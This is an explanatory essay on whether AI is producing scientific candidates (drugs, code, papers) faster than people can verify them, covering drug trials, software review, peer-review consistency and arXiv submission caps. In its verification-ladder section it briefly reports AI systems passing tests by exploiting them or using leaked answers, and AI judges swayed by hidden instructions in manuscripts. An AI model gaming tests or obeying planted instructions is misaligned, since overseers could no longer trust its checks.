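# Deciding what to deploy when AI produces science faster than people can check it

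## What it takes to check a discovery before it is used

Verification is any process that gives independent grounds for believing that a new drug, material, device, proof or research finding is correct, works or is safe. Its form depends on the field. Cory-Wright points out in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that physicists rely on mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments, biologists on laboratory tests, and medical researchers on clinical trials and statistics. A candidate is a proposal that nobody has checked yet. Deployment means putting a candidate to use where it can affect people who did not make it, and most fields expect some verification first.

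For most of the history of science, plausible candidates for discoveries were slow and expensive to produce, which limited the number of bad ones. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that this was true of research papers because writing a plausible one took expertise, labour and time. AI systems have made papers much easier to write, and they also propose drugs, materials and proofs. Ma argues that checking has not become easier to the same degree. If so, it matters a great deal how large the backlog of unchecked candidates is, and how much verification capacity there is, which is the number of candidates that a system of checks can process in a given time at a given standard.

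### From a computer's proposal to the pharmacy

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), the company developing the drug. The company used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule, so rentosertib is a fairly clear example of what happens after AI proposes a treatment.

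Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe software that ranked genes as possible drug targets using data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of publications, grant applications and trial records. A protein called TNIK came top. The company's researchers had tested the software by training it on data from before a cut-off date and checking whether it picked the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. That test shows how well the software anticipates the industry's interests, but not whether its targets lead to cures. Earlier targets for this disease had also looked promising but had not led to effective treatments.

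A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested some of them. The early ones bound tightly to the protein but were poor drugs, because liver preparations broke them down too quickly and they barely dissolved. The team redesigned the molecule and tested the new version in human cells, mice and rats. All of this took about 18 months. The company says it usually takes two and a half to four years.

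Up to this point, the people checking the drug worked for or with the people who wanted it to succeed, but an outside regulator had to agree before humans could take it. In the phase I trial, 78 healthy volunteers took the drug or a placebo while researchers watched for side effects and measured how the body absorbed and cleared it. The trade publication AJMC reports that it took 30 months to get from the start of target discovery to the end of this stage.

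Phase II trials are the first look at whether a drug helps patients. Seventy-one patients at 22 Chinese sites took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, one of three dosing schedules, could on average blow out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. This is encouraging, but the groups were very small, three months is short for a disease that lasts years, and the trial was designed mainly to measure safety. Drugs often stall in phase II. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report on a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* which found that AI has become good at identifying candidates, but that these still meet the same phase II bottleneck as any others. According to Bilodeau (2026), in *How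 well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than traditional ones in phase I, though that advantage may not last through later testing.

In Phase III, which is larger and longer, about 320 patients will each take rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites a registry estimate of October 2029 for the main results. Phase III should therefore take about three years, twice as long as it took to get from target to candidate molecule.

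A regulator then reviews the application. Rentosertib is years from that stage, but a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib has reached it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun a priority review of data from nearly 3,000 patients and expects to decide in mid-March 2027, about six months after accepting the application, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Some people would call zasocitinib the first AI-discovered drug to get this far, although the head of research at Nimbus, the company that found it, rejects that label. Doctors can't prescribe a drug in the ordinary way, and pharmacies can't stock it, until it is approved. No drug designed entirely by AI had completed this process anywhere in the world by August 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI制药，新痛点* (2026), and the FDA had still approved none by November.

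By the company's figures, AI saved between one and three years at the start of a process that can take more than ten. The later steps are slow for reasons that have little to do with how the molecule was found. For example, a trial that follows each patient for a year must last at least that long.

### Four questions behind one word

Calling a drug like this "verified" could mean that a claim about it is true, that it works, that it is safe, or that it is fit for release. Drugs meet some of these standards but not others more often than one might expect.

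Rentosertib is based on the claim that TNIK helps to drive scarring and that blocking it will slow the disease. But Ren and colleagues found that the molecule also blocks several other proteins at higher, though still low, concentrations, and most of those have a reported role in fibrosis as well. So the drug could succeed in phase III and biologists could still be unsure that blocking TNIK was the reason. Conversely, the company's early molecules blocked TNIK in a test tube, but would have been useless as pills.

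Safety is a separate question. A drug that 78 healthy volunteers tolerated may still harm older people with failing lungs who take it every day for a year. Trials supply facts, but someone still has to weigh them when deciding whether to release the drug. That decision also depends on how ill the patients are, what else they can take (the approved drugs slow this disease without reversing it) and what happens to them while they wait.

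Other fields need to answer fewer of the four questions. A theorem has to be true but usually needs no safety trial. For a research paper, most of the work of checking goes into the first question, whether the evidence, methods and reasoning support what the paper claims. Ma calls this validity and separates it from novelty and significance, which a reviewer can often judge provisionally from an abstract and a figure. Validity takes longer to judge because the reviewer has to reconstruct the whole argument from the prose.

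A decision about release can go wrong in two ways. A wrong approval (a false positive) releases something that is harmful or does not work, and a wrong rejection (a false negative) withholds or delays something that is safe and works. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement in those 18 patients after 12 weeks on rentosertib was real or luck. If it was luck, releasing the drug on those results would have been a wrong approval. If it was real, the wait until 2029 or later is a wrong rejection, and many people who have the disease today will die before then. For the same evidence, a stricter standard makes wrong approvals rarer and wrong rejections more common. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and delaying a good drug also harms patients.

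### How much a passed check is worth

Checks differ enormously in what passing them shows. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out parts of research and choose their own next steps, ranks checks by whether passing entails that the claim is true and whether the system being checked can pass even if the claim isn't true. Its ladder has eight rungs, of which these five matter most here:

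| Kind of check | Rung | Does passing entail that the claim is true? | Can a false claim pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | 1 | Yes, for the statement as formally written | No, but the formal statement may not match the intended one |
| Executable tests, such as running code on known cases | 2 | Only for the cases in the test | Sometimes, if the system exploits the test |
| Physical experiment | 3 | Only for the samples and properties measured | Sometimes, if the instruments miss what matters |
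| Human expert judgement | 6 | No | Yes, since a persuasive account can mislead experts |
| A model's own opinion | 8 | No | Easily |

Formal proof ranks highest because persuasive writing cannot influence a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Checks such as tracing a claim to its cited sources rank between physical experiments and human experts. Tracing can confirm that a source exists and supports the sentence, but the conclusion may still be wrong. Grading by an AI model ranks lowest, and the model is often grading its own work. Ding and colleagues list the known faults of such judges: they favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own output, and hidden instructions in a manuscript can sway them.

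Ranking executable tests above physical experiments seems debatable. According to the survey, a system that overfits its test data or finds leaked answers earns the same score as one that reasoned correctly. It is hard to see how a molecule could pass a test on a liver preparation in either of these ways. But physical experiments have limits too. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, and later scrutiny cast doubt on how it had identified them. Clinical trials belong with physical experiments because they measure what happens to real patients, but they cover only the outcomes, doses and kinds of patient that their designers included.

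Ding and colleagues insist that the ladder ranks checks, not systems, because one system usually makes several claims and each may have had a different check. With rentosertib, for example, instruments measured how tightly the molecule binds to TNIK. The evidence that TNIK matters came at first from the software's own scores, and the evidence that patients benefit still comes from one small trial. People can easily treat the solid measurement as support for the other claims too, which the survey describes as a recurring failure in its field. Most of the AI research agents it covers work in areas where only the weaker checks are available.

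A check can also sit on a high rung without addressing the question that matters. A regulator cannot use a proof assistant to find out whether a pill helps people breathe. Only human judgement, on the sixth rung, can settle whether to release a discovery, however good the supporting evidence is.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a field produces 100 candidates a year and can check all of them. Then the number of candidates begins to double every year, while the capacity to check them grows by 5 per cent a year. In the first year, 200 candidates arrive and the field checks 105, leaving 95 unchecked. In the second, 400 arrive and the field checks about 110, so the backlog grows to about 385. In the third, 800 arrive and the field checks about 116, leaving a backlog of roughly 1,070. At the third year's rate of checking, clearing that backlog would take more than nine years even if no new candidates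 arrived.

A one-off increase in checking capacity would not clear the backlog. If the field had started with the capacity to check 200 candidates a year instead of 100, about 750 would still be waiting after three years, mostly because the number of candidates grows faster than the capacity to check them. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares AI drug discovery to a Ferrari stuck behind a one-lane toll booth, with phase II as the booth. According to Ma, the resources needed for each check, multiplied by the number of things to check, must stay within what the community has available. Reducing the resources each check needs therefore helps as much as adding checkers.

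The doubling is an assumption chosen to show the mechanism. The calculation also treats every candidate as needing the full, expensive check, but many never do. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds by computer on the way to zasocitinib. Insilico Medicine makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules in each programme, and 13 of the 31 candidates it had put forward for development by July 2026 had clearance for human trials. Most eliminations happen during screening, where cheap, error-prone checks decide which candidates get an expensive one. If screening removes the surplus, the number of proposals can double without doubling the queue for trials.

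How much this helps depends on whether the cheap checks reject the right candidates. In medicine, they work well for identifying molecules that will not dissolve, but much less well for predicting whether a drug will help a varied group of patients. Phase II trials test this, and many drugs fail at that stage.

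## Whether AI output is outrunning the capacity to check it

To show that a backlog like this is forming in real research, and that it will last, someone would have to defend four premises:

1. AI makes candidates much cheaper to produce.
2. Checking them does not become cheaper at the same rate.
3. Candidates are too unreliable to use until somebody has checked them.
4. AI cannot soon do the checking itself.

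If all four are true, the supply of usable discoveries will grow only as fast as the capacity to verify them, however good AI becomes at proposing ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use a distinction from the philosophy of science between discovery (coming up with ideas) and justification (finding out whether they have merit). They think AI has sped up discovery far more than justification. How true that is depends a lot on the field.

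### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, analysed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models, covering many fields. The team, mostly from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, also surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About three quarters of the scientists said that AI saves them time, and the average saving was nearly seven hours a week. That is less than a fifth of a 40-hour week, so the time saved could not by itself produce a very large increase in new candidates. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, the scientists put nearly 30 per cent of the saved time into producing more research and about a fifth into experiments and data collection.

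Forty-one per cent of the scientists had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than three years earlier, while about 25 per cent had a smaller one. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. When asked what held their work back most, the scientists most often named physical experiments and data collection. Twenty-four per cent gave this answer overall, as did 30 per cent of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

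These figures are consistent with the bottleneck argument but don't prove it. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The survey also recorded scientists' impressions rather than counts of hypotheses, and a backlog can grow because a grant ended or a technician left. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not looked at the quality of the waiting ideas, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A quarter of the scientists reported that their backlogs shrank, which would be surprising if AI only produced ideas. AI can also help test them, especially when the test is a computation.

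The survey has more data on smaller checks, such as reading through code that AI has written. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter, so more than half keep at least three quarters of the time they save. For everyday work, checking reduces the benefit of AI but seldom cancels it. But in laboratory science, a check can be as much work as an experiment. If a model predicts what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and test it.

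*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers outside the chat, which the messages can't show. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and much of this use probably makes research easier without adding new candidates for anyone to check.

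Scientists may also be changing what they work on. About half of those in the Codreanu survey said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which Sina describes as questions with plenty of data and fairly easily verified answers. That would keep the backlog down, but it would also leave harder questions unstudied.

### Two studies of software

Software is a good place to look for a bottleneck because programmers adopted AI early and online platforms record each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to include AI users. With all the tools up to and including autonomous agents,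 developers wrote about 17 times as much code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved bundles of changes) but worked on only 50 per cent more projects, and releases (packaged versions of a program) rose by 30 per cent.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the product. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month to 44 by April 2026. The changes also became larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI probably caused at least a 1.5-fold rise. The rest of the increase occurred among users and non-users of AI at the same time, so He and colleagues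 could not tell how much of it came from AI.

| | Demirer and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | More than 100,000 on GitHub | 802 at one company |
| Code changes | 180% more commits | About twice as many pull requests per developer |
| Finished products | 30% more releases | Not measured |
| Sign of quality | No rise in use of new apps in four marketplaces | No rise in the share of changes that reverse earlier ones |

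These results are compatible. The GitHub developers also opened about 2.5 times as many pull requests, but much of that gain disappeared before release. He and colleagues measured output only up to the pull request, so they cannot say whether the company's customers got twice as much useful software.

The company kept up with its own output mostly by moving review to machines. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Human reviewers looked at 89 per cent of pull requests before the surge and 68 per cent by the end, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Each human reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from a first human review to merging. An organisation whose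 people cannot check everything as they used to can avoid a backlog by having them look at a smaller share of candidates and comment on fewer. A count of waiting candidates will not reveal this change.

It is hard to tell whether this did any harm. If lenient reviews had let through many more serious bugs, engineers should have had to reverse a larger share of changes. Instead, reversals per developer rose more slowly than the number of changes. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But many defects do not lead to a reversal, and neither does code that works today but will be difficult to maintain in three years.

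Demirer and colleagues explain their shrinking gains with a weak-link model. At each stage, people combine what AI has produced with their own effort, and the two are poor substitutes, so extra code does little to make up for a missing reviewer. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without more human effort, and at high values it could replace that effort. If code and effort count equally at a stage and effort stays fixed, multiplying the code by *C* multiplies output by ((*C*⁻³ + 1) / 2)^(−1/3). Doubling the code then raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent.

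The human effort in this model includes deciding what to build and launching it, as well as verification, and people then have to want the product. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet. The 30 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that people are the bottleneck than that checking specifically is.

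### Using candidates that nobody has checked

By the end of the period He and colleagues studied, about a third of the company's pull requests had no human review. That counts against the premise that candidates are too unreliable to use if no person has checked them. Software companies can take this risk because automated tests catch many mistakes and engineers can often reverse the ones that get through. Doctors cannot reverse a year of treatment with a harmful drug, and most drugs that enter human trials fail. The risk of skipping a check depends on how much damage a bad candidate does before somebody withdraws it, and on the base rate, the share of candidates that are good before any check.

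Research findings fall somewhere in between, because a journal can retract a paper but other people may already have relied on it. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted a study of AI's effect on scientific research that reported large gains in the discovery of new materials. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) referred to it the following April. In May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its findings. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for what builds up when researchers carry AI contributions into later claims without enough scrutiny. The same thing can evidently happen with a paper by a human author.

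### Whether AI can do the checking

If AI could check candidates as easily as it produces them, there would be no bottleneck. AI comes closest to this when the check is a computation. The proof assistant Lean took hours to check about 17 million lines of a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, though mathematicians expect that understanding the proof may take years.

Physical tests are harder to speed up. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Still, some physical testing is getting faster. The US National Science Foundation has given Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory where researchers can remotely request a protein with a certain function. AI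 designs the protein, and machines make and test it. According to Sina, the plan is to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, at less than $70 of grant money each. This would greatly increase capacity for one kind of test, but it would not shorten clinical trials.

AI can also do some of the work of expert reviewers, but adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number would suggest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that AI reviewers find valid problems that humans miss, but repeat one another's criticisms far more than human reviewers do.

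Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that AI cannot give the final justification for its own claims, and that agreement among AI models is not independent verification. This is a good reason not to let a model approve its own work, but a weaker reason to keep AI out of checking altogether. The proof checker Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, and when a robot measures a protein, the result depends on the protein, not on what the model that designed it predicted.

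The premise is only that AI cannot do the checking *soon*. Codreanu expects people will still have to validate results in the short and medium term, even if models get very good, because clinical testing, replication and expert judgement are central to the scientific method. This seems right for clinical testing, since a trial has to wait for the disease to run its course. The argument seems weaker for expert judgement. The software company handed much of its reviewing to machines within months, although nobody had shown that the machines were as good as the people they replaced.

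### If testing was already scarce

On one view, the backlog of untested ideas is real, but AI did not cause the shortage of testing capacity and has not made it much worse. Laboratories had more ideas than they could test long before AI, and phase II trials were already holding up drug development. Suppose a laboratory has 50 ideas a year and can test ten of them. If AI gives it 500 ideas, it can still test ten. It makes no fewer discoveries than before, and the 490 untested ideas do little harm.

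The extra ideas could even help, because the laboratory can now choose the best ten out of 500, but only if it can tell which are best without testing them. Otherwise the extra ideas don't help, and sorting through them takes time away from experiments.

Better candidates would also reduce the average number of tests needed for each success. If the share of candidates that work rose from one in ten to one in five, a field would get twice as many successes without any new laboratories. Larger effects are also easier to detect. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients to show it. A trial the size of rentosertib's phase III would then need about 80 patients instead of 320.

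But a smaller trial still has to follow each patient for just as long, and it is worse at finding rare harms. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that any of 80 people taking the drug will have it. It is also not yet clear whether AI-discovered drugs keep their phase I advantage in the trials that matter most here, which test whether a drug works.

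### How far the gap could widen

Mo has extrapolated that the gap between AI output and people's capacity to check it could widen by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. The lower figure assumes that output triples each year relative to checking capacity, and the higher one that it grows almost eightfold each year.

The extrapolation assumes that human capacity stays constant. If capacity instead grew by half every year, it would be 7.6 times as large after five years, but the gap would still widen by a factor of between 33 and about 4,000. Hiring more people would therefore not solve the problem if output grew this fast. A more serious problem with the extrapolation is that it leaves out checks by machines. At the software company, the number of human reviewers grew far more slowly than the number of pull requests, but automated review covered most of the code within months. It is also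 hard to see who would pay to produce thousands of times as many candidates if people could use almost none of them. Mo's range is a reasonable estimate of how much the gap would widen if nobody reacted to it, but people react to much smaller gaps.

Forecasts differ on how much AI will speed up scientific progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into five to ten. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) is ambivalent about the size of such predictions but accepts that AI will transform science. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI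 to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. If testing and approval took up a fifth of the time between an idea and its use, and did not get faster, making everything else instantaneous would speed up the whole process only fivefold. In medicine the share is much larger. If AI had done the early work on rentosertib in an afternoon, patients would get the drug about 18 months sooner, but phase III alone should take twice that long. Running many more trials at once would produce more new drugs, but each would take as long as before, and the trials would need more patients, hospitals and money. Amodei's forecast depends on those things changing quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that they will. The faster forecasts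 are easier to believe for mathematics and some kinds of software, where computers can do much of the checking.

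## Peer review as a check on research claims

Peer review is the usual check on research findings, most of which never go through a proof assistant or a clinical trial. Other researchers in the field read a manuscript and advise an editor or conference committee on whether to publish it.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how peer review worked in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers read a batch of manuscripts, scored them and discussed them with one another. More senior researchers, called area chairs, oversaw the discussion and recommended a decision. Everyone worked unpaid, and reviewers were not required to run the authors' code or repeat their experiments.

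Reviewers sometimes redo a calculation that looks wrong, but they cannot repeat a two-year study of mice. Careful reading can expose a gap in the reasoning, a badly chosen statistical test or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. It rarely exposes invented data, because competently invented data look real. Journals can require authors to share data and code, and *Science* has worked with a company called DataSeer to check whether its authors comply (Phelan, 2026, *First Editorial of 2026*). Shared files let others rerun the analysis, but someone still has to do that work.

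### The same papers before two committees

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014 and 2021 they picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs and reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues ran the second.

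| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if both committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 49% | About 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

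The figures for random choice assume that each committee accepts a share *p* of the papers by lottery. The two would then disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the papers, which is 35.1 per cent when *p* is 0.227. The real committees disagreed about a third less often, but different reviewers would still have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

The committees' disagreement is less alarming if the question is whether the papers were sound, because reviewers also score novelty and interest. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient markers, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. In 2021 the organisers accepted any paper that either committee wanted unless it had a fatal flaw, and they turned down only four on that ground. So most of the 203 split decisions were probably about how good or interesting a paper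 was, and few were about a decisive error. But each of those four papers had a committee that was ready to accept it. Agreement would not have proved the committees right either, since two committees that judged papers only by counting references would always agree.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how the 2014 papers had fared seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores correlated with more citations. They concluded that the process identified weak papers well but was poor at identifying strong ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find, and citations measure influence better than truth. But the 2021 results fit the same pattern. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special attention, and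 agreed on only three. If a conference responded to a surge in submissions by accepting a smaller share, its decisions would probably become more arbitrary.

Consistency did not get worse between the two experiments, although submissions grew more than fivefold. Peer review can apparently stay as consistent when submissions increase, provided the number of reviewers grows too. But people wrote nearly all of those papers without AI, so the finding may not hold for AI-written papers.

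### More papers and invented references

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Some of this growth reflects the popularity of AI as a subject, which was already increasing submissions before chatbots could write papers. A better sign of a change is the growth of arXiv, a website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed). It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then doubled again in two. The growth was uneven. Submissions in arXiv's AI category rose about sixfold in those two years,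 according to Torres (2026), in *No. 028*.

At some conferences, the number of reviewers has kept pace with the number of papers. NeurIPS had 1,474 reviewers for 1,678 papers in 2014 and, by its own count, 21,921 for 21,575 in 2025. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, had 18,054 reviewers for 19,525 submissions in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). They wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. These totals don't show how experienced the reviewers were or how long they spent on each paper.

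In language technology, the number of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) describes a shortage at the service that reviews papers for the field's main conferences. Between its January and May rounds, submissions rose by 62 per cent to 17,087, while the number of reviewers rose by 23 per cent to 10,636. Assuming three reviews per paper, the average load rose from 3.7 to 4.8 papers per reviewer. The number of qualified area chairs barely changed, from 1,415 to 1,424. The organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and admitted that the quality of reviews might suffer. They attributed the strain to too many good-faith, properly formatted papers rather than to junk.

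Invented references are easier to count than bad papers. Huxiu interviewed Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led an audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. His team found about four invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 per cent of the affected papers. Topaz began the work after a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary he was polishing. He missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor queried it.

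Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in biomedical papers and on three preprint sites, and estimated that at least 146,932 invented ones appeared in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. An invented reference shows that the authors cited something they cannot have read and that no reviewer got it removed, although looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks. The paper's main finding may still be true.

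### What good writing used to show

Reviewers short of time have long treated polished technical prose as a rough sign of careful work. The sign was never reliable, but people who could explain a difficult result precisely had usually spent a long time on it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether that still holds, using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024.

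Researchers studying AI's effect on scientific output first had to identify which papers AI had helped to write. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They then looked for the model's word patterns in later abstracts and treated each author as an AI user from the first paper that showed them. Compared with similar authors who had not adopted AI, the adopters posted 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, 53 per cent more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60 per cent more on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The increase was between 43 and 89 per cent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with between 24 and 46 per cent for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. So some of the extra papers probably come from capable scientists whose main obstacle was writing in English.

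The team then scored the complexity of each preprint's writing by the length of its sentences and words, and checked which preprints a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published by June 2024. Papers written without AI were more likely to be published when their writing was more complex, while AI-assisted papers were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal.

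Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these differences. They ran their detector only on abstracts, and it would miss authors who heavily edited the AI's text. Authors who were about to write more papers anyway may also have been more likely to take up AI. The study's measure of quality is peer review itself, so if reviewers marked papers down for sounding like a chatbot, the reversal would partly reflect their suspicion rather than weaker science. Either way, complex prose in an AI-assisted paper no longer predicts a good reception. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead judge papers by their authors' reputations and universities, which would hurt the outsiders whom AI has helped to write.

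### Thorp's complaint and a reply

Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote in July 2026 that AI is making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. In *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), he argues that AI speeds up research and writing, so journals receive more papers, and more of those papers contain errors that AI introduced. Software can flag false references, odd wording and manipulated images, but a person still has to interpret each flag, write to the authors and decide what to do.

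In *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp writes that AI checking tools are improving his journals' papers, but that he has to find money for the licences and for the people who read the reports. So "slower" and "more expensive" describe the work inside a journal like his, but "worse" is a better description of the manuscripts it receives than of the papers it publishes.

Zhao Bin of Fudan University answered Thorp in 虎嗅's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026), which also prints a Chinese translation of the editorial. Zhao blames "publish or perish", under which students need papers to graduate and academics need them to keep their jobs. People faked and padded papers before AI, and AI made it easier. Zhao also complains that Thorp gives no figures for rejections, false alarms or frauds that got through, and that he ignores the labour AI saves elsewhere in science. França and Monserrat similarly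 warned in 2024 that academic metrics encourage careless use of AI.

Zhao is right that the editorial lacks data, though the conferences had already published some. At ICLR, at least three people examined each paper that the reference checker flagged, which is the kind of extra work Thorp describes. Incentives explain why people want more papers, but not why arXiv's submissions doubled in two years, since academics were under pressure to publish in 2016 as well. Writing has become easier, which explains the timing better. Changing how universities hire and promote might still be the best remedy, but it would take years, and journals and conferences have to deal with the submissions they are getting now.

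### Limits on what comes in

The quickest remedy is to cap submissions. Since October 2026 arXiv has limited each person to two a calendar month, a policy Boboris calls a stopgap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result (Gault 2026). The cap is aimed at those authors, but the blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits, so large collaborations can take turns. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them, while a productive mathematician working alone could submit only two. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so two mistaken rejections would shut an honest author out until the next month (theHigherGeometer 2026).

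Funders face the same problem with grant applications. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted at most six applications a year from any one lead researcher. Few people send more than six, so the cap mainly stops mass submission. But it also limits scientists who run large laboratories on several grants, and those who join many collaborations, because a joint application counts towards each leader's six. If one application in five succeeds and the outcomes are independent, a researcher who submits six has about a 26 per cent chance of getting no grant that year.

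arXiv has also restricted who may submit and what. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address used to be enough. This keeps out competent newcomers who don't know anybody in the field. Its computer science section no longer takes survey articles that have not passed peer review. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, found that AI-written text was more common in surveys, but that there were almost six times as many AI-written papers of other kinds. The rule could remove half the papers in the category on computers and society while leaving most of the AI-written ones alone, which makes it a poor filter.

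A submission fee would make people pay for the reviewers' attention they use. At $100 a paper, someone submitting 50 machine-written manuscripts would owe $5,000. But a rich laboratory could easily afford $100, while a student in a poor country might not be able to. Paper mills, which sell authorship to people who need publications, could add the fee to their prices. Waivers would help the student, but the mills' customers could apply for them too. A fee also gives the publisher a reason to welcome more submissions.

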